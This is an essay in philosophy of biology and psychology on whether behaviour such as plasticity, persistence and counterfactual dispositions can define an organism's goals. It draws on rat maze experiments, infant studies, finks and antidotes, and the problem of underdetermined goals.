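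It can also be hard to say what counts as one mechanism. It would be odd if a rat that planned all its routes with a single map in its brain were less goal-directed than a rat with a hundred separate habits. Bennett can avoid this result because he counts generalisations that link one kind of stimulus with one kind of movement, and no such generalisation covers all the routes that a rat with a map can take. He also treats legitimacy as a matter of degree. In his view, a goal that unites thousands of mechanisms is fully legitimate, and one that unites a handful is "permissible but not very good".

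Levin and Resnik defend goal descriptions on more practical grounds. They compare someone who explains cells only by their electrical connections to someone who refuses to believe in computer algorithms and uses only the equations for electron flow. They also cite an experiment in which a stimulus during the first 24 hours led an animal to regrow a leg over the next year and a half. They argue that cells must manage much of this process themselves, since the experimenter does so little. But a small trigger can have a large and lasting effect without any goal, as when a match starts a forest fire. The leg would be better evidence of a goal if it still grew correctly after experimenters had disrupted its growth in several different ways.

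### The same place or the same turn

Psychologists have tried to find out whether rats learn an outcome or a set of movements. Clark Hull held that a rat in a maze learns to respond to particular stimuli with particular movements. Edward Tolman held that it learns how things in its surroundings are related and uses this to reach the food. In 1946 Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish designed an experiment, separate from the one with the fan of paths, to test these two views against each other.

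Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response Learning*, describes a cross-shaped maze in which rats started sometimes from the north arm and sometimes from the south. For one group, the food was always in the same place. If it was in the west arm, a rat had to turn right from the north and left from the south. For the other group, the experimenters moved the food so that the same turn led to it from either start.

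A rat that learned only turns would need two habits for the same-place task and one for the same-turn task, so on Hull's view the same-turn group should have learned faster. Instead, the same-place group did. Whyte (2009), in *An Assessment of Response, Direction, and Place Learning by Rats*, reports that every rat in the same-place group reached ten errorless trials in a row, while only three of the eight rats in the same-turn group did so within 72 trials. Tolman and his colleagues concluded that a disposition to head for the goal is simpler and more primitive than a disposition to turn right.

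The experiment had not ruled out another explanation. Blodgett, McCutchan and Mathews pointed out in 1949 that if the food is always in the west arm, a rat can succeed by always heading west at the junction. They moved the whole maze between positions in the room to separate the place from the direction and the turn. Rats that had only the place to go by made the most errors, and rats that could keep to one direction made the fewest.

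In 2003 Darlene Skinner and colleagues obtained a similar result. They moved the maze sideways between trials, so that a rat had to turn right in one position and left in the other to reach the same spot in the room. Most of the rats never got 18 out of 20 trials right. But the researchers suspected that the two positions looked so alike that the rats had not noticed the move. When they rotated the maze instead, rats learned to reach the place as quickly as others learned to make the same turn or head in the same direction each time. Whyte found the same difference between sideways moves and rotation in rats that had to swim to a hidden platform.

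We can therefore infer little from these failures about what the rats were after. A rat that can't tell that someone has moved the maze lacks the information it needs to change its turn, however much it wants the food. Even a rat that relies on a fixed turn may be making that turn to get food. The experiments are better evidence about how rats find their way to food than about whether food is their goal. Like the chocolate milk experiment, the place task can't show whether a rat is after the food or the place.

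Another design shows why the number of trials matters so little. In a 1996 study that Whyte describes, Packard and McGaugh always started their rats from the same arm and put the food in the same place, so going to the place and making the usual turn both led to the food on every trial. After 28 trials, the researchers started each rat once from the opposite arm, and most of the control rats went to the place where the food had been. In a second test of this kind, after 28 more trials, most of them made their usual turn, which took them away from that place. Chang and Gold later found a similar change. Five of their six rats chose the place after 20 trials, but the rats preferred the turn in every test from the fortieth trial on.

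Ordinary trials could not have revealed this change, because the rats took the same path to the food before and after it, but a single run from the opposite arm revealed it. After the change, the rats' route fitted Bennett's description of a single mechanism much better than it had at the start. It would still be rash to conclude that the rats had lost their goal, because they might well have turned back when they found the arm empty.

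Later studies of place and turn learning gave mixed results, which Goodman explains by differences in procedure. Rats learn places faster when there are plenty of landmarks outside the maze, and turns faster when there are few or none. Short gaps between trials help them learn places, while gaps of 15 to 30 minutes help them learn turns. Stress also favours turn learning. The psychologist Frank Restle had concluded by 1957 that rats are not by nature either place learners or turn learners. So Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish had shown that rats can readily learn to reach one place by different movements, but not that they generally learn this way.

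### What infants make of varied paths

People seem to treat varied routes as a sign of a goal well before they could follow an argument about coincidence. The evidence comes mainly from how long infants look, since they tend to look longer at what they do not expect. In an experiment by Amanda Woodward, infants of six and nine months watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys. The experimenter then swapped the toys behind a screen. Infants looked longer when the hand went to the old spot and grasped the other toy than when it went to the new spot and grasped the same toy, as if they had expected it to reach for the same toy again. They showed no such expectation when a rod replaced the hand.

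*The role of behavioral cues in understanding goal-directed actions in infancy* (Biro, Csibra and Gergely, 2007) describes experiments in which Biro and Leslie gave a wooden rod some features of an agent by making it move by itself and have a noticeable effect on a toy. Older infants, up to a year old, then treated the toy as the rod's goal, but the youngest, at about six months, did so only if the rod also reached the toy in varied ways. Csibra (2008), in *Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants*, obtained a similar result with a box that slightly varied its approach, and concluded that variability is the most important behavioural cue.

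The goal infants attribute also seems to depend on which part of an action stays the same while the rest varies. Woo (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, reports that three-month-olds took the object to be the goal if they had seen someone reach for the same object wherever it was, and the place to be the goal if the person had reached for the same place whatever was there.

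These experiments show how people attribute goals, but not that they are right to do so. The rod and the box presumably had no goals of their own, so the infants were probably mistaken about both. Attributing goals in this way may still serve infants well at home, where most things that reach the same end in several ways are people or pets. But to find out how often infants are wrong, a psychologist would need another way to tell which things have goals.

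## Goals that are never reached

The infants in these experiments watched hands and rods that reached a toy, and the argument from coincidence also starts from cases where the outcome is reached. But much behaviour that seems to have a goal fails to reach it. A homing missile may follow a decoy and miss the aircraft. People have spent years looking for the Holy Grail, a cup that probably never existed. If having a goal consists in reaching an outcome by several routes, these people had no goal, because none of them found the Grail.

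An isolated failure is only a small problem for Braithwaite's account. The capable rat fails under three conditions, but its behaviour is still plastic with respect to the food. Likewise, a missile that followed one decoy would have hit the aircraft under many other conditions.

Behavioural criteria are harder to apply to systems that never succeed. Tugby mentions machines that overshoot their target every time and never recover, a fault that Rosenblueth and colleagues had discussed in 1943. Such a machine has no past successes from which an observer could infer its variancy (the range of conditions under which it would reach its goal). The philosopher Lowell Nissen called accounts like Braithwaite's "trial and success" theories for this reason.

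### The exchange of 1950

Richard Taylor's dispute with Rosenblueth and Wiener took up three papers in the October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science*. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor examined the paper they had written with Bigelow. He noted, for example, that by their definition a perfectly still object behaves if other things move around it. In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that he seemed to object to nearly everything they had written, including their statement that a system may reach a final condition.

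The final condition causes trouble when the goal does not exist. The 1943 definition requires this condition to relate the system to some other object or event, and nobody can stand in such a relation to a cup that never existed. Feedback makes the difficulty worse, because Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow suggested that all purposeful behaviour requires signals from the goal at some time, and a nonexistent cup cannot send signals.

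This requirement is too strong even for missiles, because a missile that follows a decoy responds to signals from the decoy. Rosenblueth and Wiener could have required only signals of the kind that the goal would normally send. That would cover the missile and a robin that attacks its reflection in a window as if to drive off a rival. It would not cover the search for the Grail, since nobody knows what signals a Grail would normally send.

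According to Tugby, Rosenblueth and Wiener maintained that observing a system in varied situations is enough to identify its goal. They also faulted Richard Taylor for giving no account of purpose himself. Taylor admitted the omission but denied that it weakened his criticisms, and he offered an account in terms of desires and beliefs. He used both words broadly, so that someone whose chair collapses counts as having believed it would hold them, even if they had never thought about it.

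According to Tugby, Richard Taylor raised the problem of missing goals in this second paper. Taylor's own account deals with it easily, because someone can want the Grail and believe that it lies in a certain church whether or not the Grail exists. But a behaviourist criterion cannot refer to desires and beliefs, and it is doubtful whether a missile has any, even in Taylor's broad sense.

An observer can learn more about a failed search than the phrase "trial and success" suggests, because failed searches also follow a pattern. As Russell noted, an organism that fails usually keeps going and may change its method. Someone looking for the Grail might visit one church after another, examine the old cups in each and leave. An observer could reasonably infer that they were looking for a particular cup without ever seeing them find it. Turning this inference into a definition is harder.

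### If the door had opened

Israel Scheffler's example, which Tugby retells, is a dog stuck in a cave that paws at the closed door. The dog seems to be trying to get out, but nobody opens the door and it never leaves. A behaviourist can try to define its goal by what it would have done in other circumstances:

The dog's pawing is directed at leaving the cave if and only if, had the door opened, the dog would have left.

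The second half of this definition is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened in circumstances that did not arise. Woodfield saw in 1976 that Braithwaite's account would need to be counterfactual too. Braithwaite's idea of a variancy is already close to this, since it includes conditions that never arise, and Nagel described the regulation of water in the blood in similar terms. Because Kodaj defines a goal by a disposition, he can say that a foetus was developing into a healthy baby even if an accident kills it at three months.

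To count as persistent, the dog must also be ready to deal with difficulties on the way out, perhaps by squeezing through if the door opens only a little. But the definition fails if the air outside is freezing. When the door opened, the dog would feel the cold on its nose and decide to stay. The counterfactual that the dog would make its way out if the door opened is then false, although the dog was trying to leave until that moment. Tugby draws this objection from Nissen.

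A defender might answer that the dog's goal was to get out to somewhere warm. That could be true of a particular dog, and an experimenter could look for signs of it on other days. But if the only evidence is that the dog turned back, the defender has redefined the goal to fit the result.

The counterexample depends on a change of goal at the last moment, so one could try to exclude such changes:

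Had the door opened and the dog's goal not changed, the dog would have left.

This gives the right answer about the freezing air, but it uses the word "goal" to define having a goal. Someone who did not already know the dog's goal could not tell whether that goal had changed. The statement may still be true and useful to the dog's owner. It fails only as what Braithwaite and Nagel wanted, a reduction of goals to something else.

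On Braithwaite's behalf, Woodfield suggested a proviso that does not mention goals, namely that the behaviour would have ended in the outcome if no obstacle had been present. He counted the absence of anything essential as an obstacle too. Nobody could list all the obstacles, which might include cold air, a snake on the path and the smell of a wolf, so the proviso needs a general definition of an obstacle. The obvious definition is that an obstacle is whatever prevents the outcome, but the proviso then means only that the dog would have left unless something had stopped it.

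This proviso excludes almost nothing. Suppose another dog scratches at the door out of boredom and is content to stay in the cave. If the door opened and a rabbit ran past, this dog would chase it outside and get around whatever was in the way. Under Woodfield's wording, the absence of a rabbit is an obstacle, so the bored dog's scratching counts as directed at leaving the cave.

Another possibility is to ask what the dog would do in ideal conditions, but which conditions are ideal depends on the goal. An open door is ideal for a dog that is trying to get out, while a solid door is better for one that wants something to scratch. "Ordinary conditions" avoids this circularity if it means the conditions that usually hold. But if it freezes on most days at the cave, freezing air is ordinary, and the dog that turns back once again counts as having no goal.

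### Finks and antidotes

Philosophers have tried very similar repairs in defining dispositions, properties such as fragility or solubility that concern what a thing would do. On a simple analysis, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. Tugby shows that the history of such analyses closely matches the debate about goals.

On the simple analysis, a wire is live if and only if current would flow through any conductor that touched it. In 1994 C. B. Martin argued against this analysis by imagining a machine, the "electro-fink", that switches off the power at the instant a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live until then, even though no current would flow if a conductor touched it. A fink is something that removes a disposition as soon as the conditions for showing it arise.

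The freezing air is a fink for the dog's goal because it removes the goal just when the dog could have reached it. Tugby points out that critics of Nagel thought of such cases more than a decade before Martin's paper. In 1981, for example, Nissen described someone who wants to unlock a door but would give up if the lock looked intimidating.

David Lewis answered Martin in 1997 by noting that finks usually work by changing something inside the object. A glass breaks when struck because of its inner structure. Lewis's analysis therefore asks what would happen if someone struck the glass and it kept that structure for long enough to break. The same idea gives a better definition for the dog:

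Had the door opened, and had the dog kept certain inner properties for long enough, it would have left.

The definition no longer mentions the dog's goal, and it excludes the freezing air if the cold works by changing the dog's brain. But a theorist has to specify which properties the dog must keep. If it had to keep all of them, it could not notice that the door was open. If it must keep whichever properties make up its goal, the definition is circular again. Watching the dog will not show which properties it must keep, so this repair also goes beyond a strictly behaviourist criterion.

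Lewis's repair also fails when the interference comes from outside. In 1998, Alexander Bird argued against Lewis with the example of a pile of uranium above a certain mass, which is disposed to undergo a violent chain reaction. Boron rods can prevent the reaction by absorbing the radiation. The rods do not change the uranium's own properties, so the pile keeps both the disposition and its inner basis even though the reaction does not occur. The rods are an antidote, something that stops a disposition from showing without changing the thing that has it. Similarly, if there were a sheet of thick glass behind the door, the dog would keep its goal but stay in the cave even if the door opened.

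An antidote might affect everything an animal does in pursuit of a goal. Douglas Ehring described a bird of prey that tries to kill its prey but nearly always misses slightly and only wounds it. Tugby adds that unusual shadows in the bird's surroundings might be disorienting it. In those surroundings, both what the bird does and what it would do suggest that its goal is to wound.

In other counterexamples, an analysis is true of something that lacks the disposition. Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that is not fragile, but makes a noise when struck that annoys someone nearby so much that they tear it apart. Philosophers call this a mimicker. The rabbit has the same role in the case of the bored dog, and Scheffler had noted that a cat crouching at a mousehole would also go after a bowl of cream.

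Philosophers have not agreed on an analysis of fragility without counterexamples, yet nobody doubts that wine glasses are fragile or that dropping a few is a good way to test this. A similar difficulty in defining goals would not show that behaviour is poor evidence of them. Tugby thinks the difficulty gives us reason to consider treating goal-directedness as a real and irreducible property, but a behaviourist could instead accept a definition that holds only in most cases.

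### A suitable proportion of cases

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed a weaker formula for dispositions in 2008. A thing is disposed to do something in certain conditions if and only if it would do it in a suitable proportion of the cases in which those conditions hold. Tugby regards this as one of the more promising recent proposals. For the dog it becomes:

The dog's pawing is directed at leaving the cave if and only if the dog would leave in a suitable proportion of cases where the door opens.

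Suppose an observer considers fifty cases that differ in the weather, the light and how far the door opens. The dog would leave in 44, turn back from freezing air in four and run into thick glass in two. Its success rate is 88 per cent, so the fink and the antidote no longer matter much. The formula is close to Braithwaite's account of plasticity, except that it requires a certain proportion of successes rather than more than one.

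It also has the same counting problem. If the observer divided the freezing cases more finely by temperature, four failures could become forty, and the success rate would fall to 44 out of 86, or about 51 per cent. The rule proposed earlier for plasticity, that two conditions count separately only if the movements that work in one would fail in the other, does not help here. The same few steps would get the dog outside in mild or freezing air, but the dog would take them only when the air was mild.

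The choice of cases matters even more for the bird of prey. If the shadows fall everywhere it hunts, it almost never kills in actual cases, though it would often kill in a landscape without them. An observer who includes landscapes without shadows because the bird is trying to kill has used the goal to choose the cases.

No single proportion is suitable for every goal. Someone who tries twenty combinations on a four-digit lock and then gives up would open it for only 20 of the 10,000 possible codes, or 0.2 per cent, but is plainly trying to open it. A dog that would go out in only 0.2 per cent of cases where the door opened is probably not trying to leave. If "suitable" just means high enough for the system to have the goal, the formula is circular. Tugby notes that Barbara Vetter has also raised a worry about triviality against the formula.

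A better standard might be how much the behaviour improves the chance of success. Someone who doesn't try the lock will not open it under any setting, so even a 0.2 per cent chance is an improvement. This standard also fits the lottery. But it does not explain why the bored dog's scratching isn't directed at leaving, because scratching might well bring someone to open the door.

### Finding out where the behaviour stops

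The counterfactual about the open door also does not connect the pawing with leaving. A dog that had been lying quietly might run out too if the door opened. Charles Taylor's account suggests a more direct test, which is to change whether the dog has to paw in order to leave. An experimenter could open a gap at the back of the cave and make sure that the dog notices it. A dog pawing in order to leave should stop and use the gap, while one pawing out of boredom may well continue.

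A similar test might work for the bird of prey, even if it has never killed anything. If its goal is only to wound, it should stop attacking once it has wounded its prey. If it keeps attacking but stops when someone gives it a dead animal, killing is a better candidate for its goal. Russell's overturned beetle provided the same kind of evidence. In each case the experimenter supplies the outcome, so the animal need not have achieved it itself.

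Finks and antidotes can spoil these tests too. For example, the dog may ignore the gap because there is a snake in it. An experimenter who suspects this can repeat the test without the snake, or see whether the dog approaches and then retreats. Varied tests can therefore provide strong evidence that an animal has a goal it has never reached, although no single result defines the goal.

Preston Stovall has recently developed the idea that plasticity and persistence concern what a system would do. Tugby describes Stovall's 2024 paper, which is about how organisms form and grow, as a formal treatment of the subjunctive stability of plasticity and persistence in biology. "Subjunctive" refers to statements about what would happen if something else happened. An embryo is in one respect an easier case than the dog, because most species have many embryos that develop successfully, which can be compared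 with one that dies. A formal treatment can clarify which pattern of subjunctive statements counts as plastic or persistent, but it would still have to exclude cases like the freezing air without relying on the goal to identify them.

Another question is what makes such statements true. Tugby suspects that the dog would have left because leaving was its goal, in which case the counterfactual cannot explain what it is to have the goal. Braithwaite could reply that the state of the dog's nerves and muscles and the layout of the cave make the counterfactual true, just as a torpedo's sensor and rudder make it true that it would have turned if the ship had turned. This reply seems reasonable, since it mentions no goal. Tugby's point does not refute the counterfactual approach, though the problem of picking out the right counterfactuals remains.

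For goals that an animal could reach but never does, the remaining objection is mainly to exact definition. Goals that do not exist, such as the Holy Grail, raise a further difficulty. If the Grail were in the next church, someone looking for it might walk past it, since nobody knows what it looks like. They might also stop at a convincing fake. Their behaviour can show what they would accept as the Grail, but the fake would also fit that description. An observer would need to know something about their beliefs to say that they wanted the Grail and not the fake.

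If a goal is impossible, there are no conditions under which it would be reached. Amateur mathematicians have spent years looking for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with only compasses and an unmarked ruler. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that there is no such method, so the proportion of cases in which they would find one is zero. Asking what they would have done if it had been possible doesn't help, because on the standard theory every counterfactual that starts from an impossibility is true, including that they would have failed anyway. Tugby admits that his own account of goals as irreducible powers may not cover impossible goals either. Yet an observer who watched one of these amateurs measure the three angles, find that they differ, throw the drawing away and start again would have little doubt about what the amateur was trying to do.

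## Which goal, when several outcomes fit the same behaviour

Suppose the amateur who keeps trying to divide an angle into three equal parts draws a circle centred on the corner of the angle. The two dividing lines cut the arc between the sides into three pieces, which are equal if and only if the three angles are equal. An amateur who throws away every drawing with unequal angles therefore throws away every drawing with unequal arcs. The discarded drawings are good evidence that the amateur has a goal, but they fit the goal of making the arcs equal as well as the goal of making the angles equal.

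This is a case of underdetermination, in which the behavioural facts are compatible with more than one goal. To state the problem exactly, say that two outcomes *G* and *H* coincide over a range of field conditions if the system reaches *G* under exactly the conditions in that range under which it reaches *H*. If they coincide over every condition under consideration, their variancies are the same, so *V(s, G)* = *V(s, H)*. The objection then runs as follows:

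1. How plastic behaviour is with respect to an outcome depends only on the variancy, so the behaviour is exactly as plastic with respect to *H* as it is with respect to *G*.
2. If *G* and *H* would also succeed or fail together when the system did not compensate, every disturbance for *G* is a disturbance for *H*.
3. Whatever the system does to stay on course for *G* then keeps it on course for *H*, so its behaviour is equally persistent with respect to both.
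4. A criterion that refers only to plasticity and persistence therefore cannot count *G* as a goal without counting *H* as one too.

The capable rat reaches the food under twelve of the maze's fifteen conditions, and it touches the food with its snout under the same twelve. Its varied successes therefore favour reaching the food and touching the food equally over chance as explanations of its behaviour. More runs of this kind would not help distinguish between the two goals.

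How serious the problem is depends on where the outcomes coincide and on what makes an outcome a goal:

- If *G* and *H* coincide only over the conditions that have arisen so far, there is a gap in the present evidence, and a new experiment could close it.
- If they coincide over every condition that the laws of nature allow, the gap is in all possible behavioural evidence.
- If nothing at all makes *G* the goal rather than *H*, there is a gap in the facts.

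Tugby points out that, for theorists who ground goals in behaviour, if no possible behavioural evidence could settle which of several goals a system has, then there is no fact about which one it has.

### The cat at the mousehole

Scheffler imagined a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. Tugby asks on what basis we could say it is trying to catch a mouse rather than a bird. In the actual conditions, the cat catches neither, so the two outcomes coincide simply because neither occurs.

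Considering what the cat would do in other conditions seems to give it too many goals. It would chase a mouse if one came out, but it would also go to a bowl of cream if someone put one down. Scheffler pointed out that many sets of field conditions include a bowl of cream and, together with what the cat is doing now, lead to its getting the cream. By Braithwaite's definition, the cat's behaviour is therefore plastic with respect to both the mouse and the cream.

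A cat crouching beside a mousehole would accept cream as well as a mouse, but it is not crouching to get cream. The best reply to the underdetermination objection uses Charles Taylor's idea that behaviour directed at an end depends on what the end requires. To catch a mouse at this hole, the cat has to wait quietly beside it. It doesn't have to do that to get cream, and could reach the bowl just as easily if it were asleep on a chair. Because the two outcomes have different conditions, an observer can look for evidence of which one the cat is pursuing.

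An observer can test this by letting the cat see a mouse run into a different hole. If the cat moves to that hole, its crouching depends on where the mouse is. Putting down a bowl of cream is a weaker test, because a cat that leaves the hole may have switched goals. The test is more informative if the cat drinks the cream and goes back to the hole, since the cream evidently did not supply what the cat was waiting for.

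The same reasoning counts against a bird as the goal, because waiting beside a mousehole does little to bring a bird within reach. It would not distinguish a mouse from a vole. But if the cat waits in the same way at the holes of both and pounces on whichever comes out, the better conclusion is that its goal is to catch a small animal, and that nothing makes the goal a mouse rather than a vole. Further evidence could settle whether the cat wants a mouse or cream, but there may be no fact about whether it wants a mouse or a vole. That is harmless, because it means only that the cat's goal is less specific than our words for its prey.

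Tugby gives a harder example. His baby son has probably cried on some nights when his parents were too deeply asleep to hear. Crying could bring him milk, play or a cuddle, so asking what the crying contributes to does not settle which of these he was crying for. Parents who wake up can offer one thing at a time and see which ends the crying, but they cannot do this for a night that is over.

Tugby thinks that intuitively there should be a determinate fact about what the goal was, and that it is hard to see how a behaviourist could provide one. A behaviourist who relies on what would have happened, despite the trouble with finks and antidotes, can say the goal was milk if only milk would have stopped the crying. In that case there is a fact, although nobody will ever find it out. If milk, play and a cuddle would each have worked, there may be no such fact. But it is not obvious that there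 should be one, since a baby can presumably be unhappy without wanting anything in particular.

### Outcomes that accompany the goal

Some outcomes regularly accompany the supposed goal, unlike mice and cream, which cats rarely get together. Kodaj considers a rat that always touches food with its snout before eating and always defecates afterwards. Touching the food and defecating both seem to count as goals by his definition.

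He replies that touching the food is part of feeding, so we can plausibly count it as part of the goal. Defecating, he says, is distinct from feeding, so an experimenter can arrange for the rat to eat without defecating.

The answer about defecation is promising but incomplete. If the rat can eat without defecating, the variancies of eating and defecating differ. But the rat's behaviour may still be plastic with respect to defecating, because the run still ends in defecation under many other conditions. The experimenter should therefore separate the two outcomes and see how the rat behaves. If it learns that eating no longer leads to defecating and still runs to the food as eagerly as before, it was not running in order to defecate. The experimenter should also make the rat defecate without giving it the food, perhaps with a laxative. If the rat still goes to the food afterwards, it must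 have had some other reason for going.

Kodaj's answer about the snout is less convincing. Something that always happens on the way to a goal need not be part of the goal, just as someone who opens a tin to eat the peaches would be quite happy to find it already open. There is no need to settle the matter by definition, because an experimenter can separate touching from eating too. The following trials would distinguish three goals that a hungry rat might have when it runs to the corner where it usually finds food:

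| Trial | If the goal is to eat | If the goal is to touch food with its snout | If the goal is to be in the usual corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food in the usual corner | Goes to the usual corner | Goes to the usual corner | Goes to the usual corner |
| Food in another corner, where the rat can smell it | Goes to the other corner | Goes to the other corner | Goes to the usual corner |
| Food in the usual corner, behind a mesh that lets the snout touch it but keeps the teeth out | Goes to the corner and tries to get past the mesh | Touches the food and stops | Stops on arrival |
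| Food in the usual corner, and a spout at the entrance that drips liquid food into the rat's mouth | Feeds at the spout | Goes on to the usual corner | Goes on to the usual corner |

Runs with the food in its usual place fit all three goals. Moving the food separates eating from being in the corner, which the chocolate milk experiment did not do. The mesh and the spout separate eating from touching.

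These trials do not rule out every accompanying outcome. Even if the rat behaves in all of them as though its goal is to eat, it could be after the taste, the swallowing or the full stomach. Each possibility requires a new experiment, and someone can always suggest another possibility. But this is true of hypotheses in any science, and as long as an experiment could separate the outcomes, the problem is only that we don't have the evidence yet.

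An experimenter can also change the rat instead of the maze. Okasha describes the psychologist Anthony Dickinson's test for whether an animal's action is goal-directed or merely a habit. A rat learns to press a lever for some outcome, and the experimenter then uses conditioning to make that outcome less attractive. If the rat keeps pressing, Dickinson counts the pressing as a habit. If it presses less, its pressing depended on the value of the outcome.

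Suppose each press produces both food and a click. If the experimenter makes the food unpleasant but not the click, and the rat stops pressing, food is the better candidate for its goal. But the experimenter must have presented the food without the click at some point, or the rat might have learned to dislike both. Dickinson's method therefore still requires separating the two outcomes, but at a different time.

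Larry Wright discusses a real case in which an experiment can separate two possible goals of plankton, constant light and constant oxygen. According to Wright, the light and oxygen around the plankton normally change together with the sun, but an experimenter can change the light alone with a lamp. The plankton follow the light, so Wright took constant light to be their goal.

However, Okasha calls the light a cue, and a cue need not be a goal. Someone who follows the signs to a railway station will walk the wrong way if a prankster has turned the signs round. By the separation test, their goal would be to follow the signs. In fact they want to reach the station, and they will stop following the signs once they realise what has happened. So if an animal keeps pursuing one of two separated outcomes, we can infer its goal only if it was able to tell that they had been separated. Plankton may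 be unable to detect that a lamp has replaced the sun. The lamp experiment makes it unlikely that they steer by oxygen, but it does not show whether they seek a certain level of light for its own sake or, in effect, use it as a sign of something else, such as safety from predators.

### Outcomes tied by law

No experiment can separate two outcomes if a law of nature ties them together. In Kodaj's examples, the rat's heart must keep beating while it eats, and the food must exert a tiny gravitational pull on the rat. He replies that we should disregard such general background conditions, which are present in any situation where the rat can live. When a wine glass breaks, its fragments also attract one another slightly, but philosophers do not think this makes it impossible to say what fragility is. Kodaj admits that the precise solution is far from obvious, but he thinks the problem is too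 general to count against his definition in particular.

A behaviourist can give a better reason for ignoring the heartbeat. The rat's heart beats under all fifteen conditions in the maze, including the three in which the rat never reaches the food, so the heartbeat occurs even without the eating. The heart would also beat whichever way the rat turned, so we can't explain a turn as something the heartbeat required. Likewise, the food pulls on the rat wherever the rat is in the maze.

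But the pull gets stronger as the rat approaches. If the rat and the food always have the same masses, the rat is within a centimetre of the food exactly when the pull exceeds a certain strength. The rat has to run to the food to experience this stronger pull, so it isn't a background condition and Kodaj's reply doesn't cover it. An experimenter could still separate the two outcomes by using a heavier piece of food, which would exert the same pull from further away.

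Many links between outcomes that seem lawlike depend on a condition an experimenter could change. A thermostat that keeps the air in a room at twenty degrees also keeps the speed of sound there at about 343 metres per second. If someone filled the room with helium, the thermostat could still hold it at twenty degrees, but sound would travel nearly three times as fast.

Nobody can change the tie between equal angles and equal arcs. Webb's doctoral dissertation, *Theory of Purposive Behavior, Desire, and Belief* (1980), considers outcomes that are tied as closely as this. It examines a thesis that Edward Tolman and the philosopher Stephen Pepper both held. According to this thesis, an agent acts with the purpose *G* if and only if it meets two conditions:

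- The agent persists until *G*. If *G* does not follow its first response, it tends to vary its responses until *G* follows one of them.
- The agent is docile with respect to *G*. On certain later occasions, it tends to reject behaviour that was unsuccessful before, and so comes more quickly to the behaviour that succeeds.

Docility goes beyond plasticity and persistence by requiring the agent to learn from its failures. Webb found that the thesis, after some refinements, survived six objections but could not meet a seventh. Suppose that *G* and *H* are lawfully equivalent, so that neither ever occurs without the other. Any response then leads to both or to neither. An agent that persists until *G* occurs therefore also persists until *H* occurs, and if it learns to reject responses that have failed to produce *G*, it also learns to reject those that have failed to produce *H*. The thesis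 thus implies that whoever has the purpose *G* also has the purpose *H*, but having one goal does not imply having the other.

Webb proposed a major modification to the thesis to meet the objection. Any successful modification must add something that can differ between *G* and *H* even though the two outcomes always occur together.

One way to separate such goals is to change what the agent can observe. Nobody can draw three equal angles without equal arcs, but an experimenter could make a drawing appear to have one without the other by giving the amateur a faulty protractor. Suppose the protractor shows three equal angles, while a piece of string laid along the arcs shows that they differ. An amateur who is satisfied with this drawing seems to care more about the angles, and one who throws it away seems to care more about the arcs. This test uses only behaviour, but it is not decisive, because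 the amateur may trust protractors more than string and may have measured the angles only as a convenient way of checking the arcs. To interpret the result, an observer needs some idea of what the amateur believes.

A theorist could also ask what the agent would do if the law failed. A rat that finds food by smell would presumably still run to it if food exerted no gravity. But no experimenter can run this trial, and we expect that result because we know how the rat's nose works.

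A behaviourist could instead accept the conclusion and say that lawfully equivalent outcomes are one goal under two descriptions. This is easy to accept for a rat or a thermostat, since nobody needs to decide whether a thermostat is aiming at a temperature or at the corresponding energy of the air molecules. It is harder to accept for people, because the amateur may never have thought about arcs and might sincerely deny caring about them. A behaviourist could count the denial as evidence, since it is behaviour, but a criterion that must also apply to rats cannot depend on verbal reports.

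If an experimenter can't even make *G* appear to occur without *H*, no possible behavioural evidence could show which of the two is the goal. For a strict behaviourist, there is then no fact about which one it is. Someone who locates goals inside the system can hold that there is still such a fact, though for a rat and two outcomes so closely tied there may well be none.

### Worms, moving strips and food

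The example of the joker's signs showed that an animal may follow something without having it as its goal. This matters most when the competing goals are broader and narrower descriptions of the same target. *Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) discusses experiments in which the zoologist Jörg-Peter Ewert showed dummies to toads. The toads responded to the dummies' size, shape and motion. For example, they approached rectangles that moved lengthwise, although no food was present.

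A worm crawling past a toad can be described as a small elongated thing moving lengthwise, as a worm, or as food. In a garden where nearly everything that moves this way is an edible worm, the toad's behaviour fits any of the three as its goal. Philosophers have similarly disputed whether the signals from a frog's eye represent black dots or flies.

Ewert's dummies separate these outcomes. A moving strip of cardboard is neither a worm nor food, yet it has the features that make a toad approach. Karen Neander, the philosopher whose account of the experiments Hill and colleagues use, adds that some worms lack these features, so a toad may ignore a worm that lies still or moves oddly. The moving strip therefore counts as the goal under a simple separation test, just as light did for the plankton. This is hard to accept, because it implies that a toad that catches a piece of cardboard has succeeded,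 when most people would say it has made a mistake.

Hill and colleagues explain such mistakes by arguing that goals and the objects of goal-directed action do not themselves start or stop the action. Markers do. In their definition, *x* is a marker for *y*, for a given organism, goal and environment, if:

1. the organism's behaviour towards *y* is directed at that goal;
2. *x* and *y* are different things;
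3. *x* is a feature of *y*, or is separate from *y* but systematically associated with it;
4. the organism could use *x* to achieve the goal.

For the toad, *y* is the worm, *x* is its shape and motion, and the goal is food.

Their main example is blood clotting. Platelets, the small cells that begin a clot, cannot detect an injury. They respond to a repeated group of three amino acids on collagen, a protein that injury exposes in the wall of a blood vessel. The same group on a fatty deposit in an artery can also set off a clot, which may block the artery even though there is no wound to close.

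Markers also help to end an action. The nutrients from a meal take hours to reach the tissues, and an animal that kept eating until they arrived would badly overeat. In mammals, stomach stretching is one of several markers that stop a meal much sooner. This complicates the method of supplying an outcome to see whether the behaviour stops. If a rat stopped eating when an experimenter inflated a balloon in its stomach, that would not show that the rat had been eating to stretch its stomach.

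The definition of a marker explains how a toad can be wrong about cardboard, but it can't establish that the toad's goal is food, because its first condition already mentions the goal. Hill and colleagues assume from the start that organisms have goals that keep them alive, such as getting food and fighting infection, and they don't offer the definition as a solution to underdetermination.

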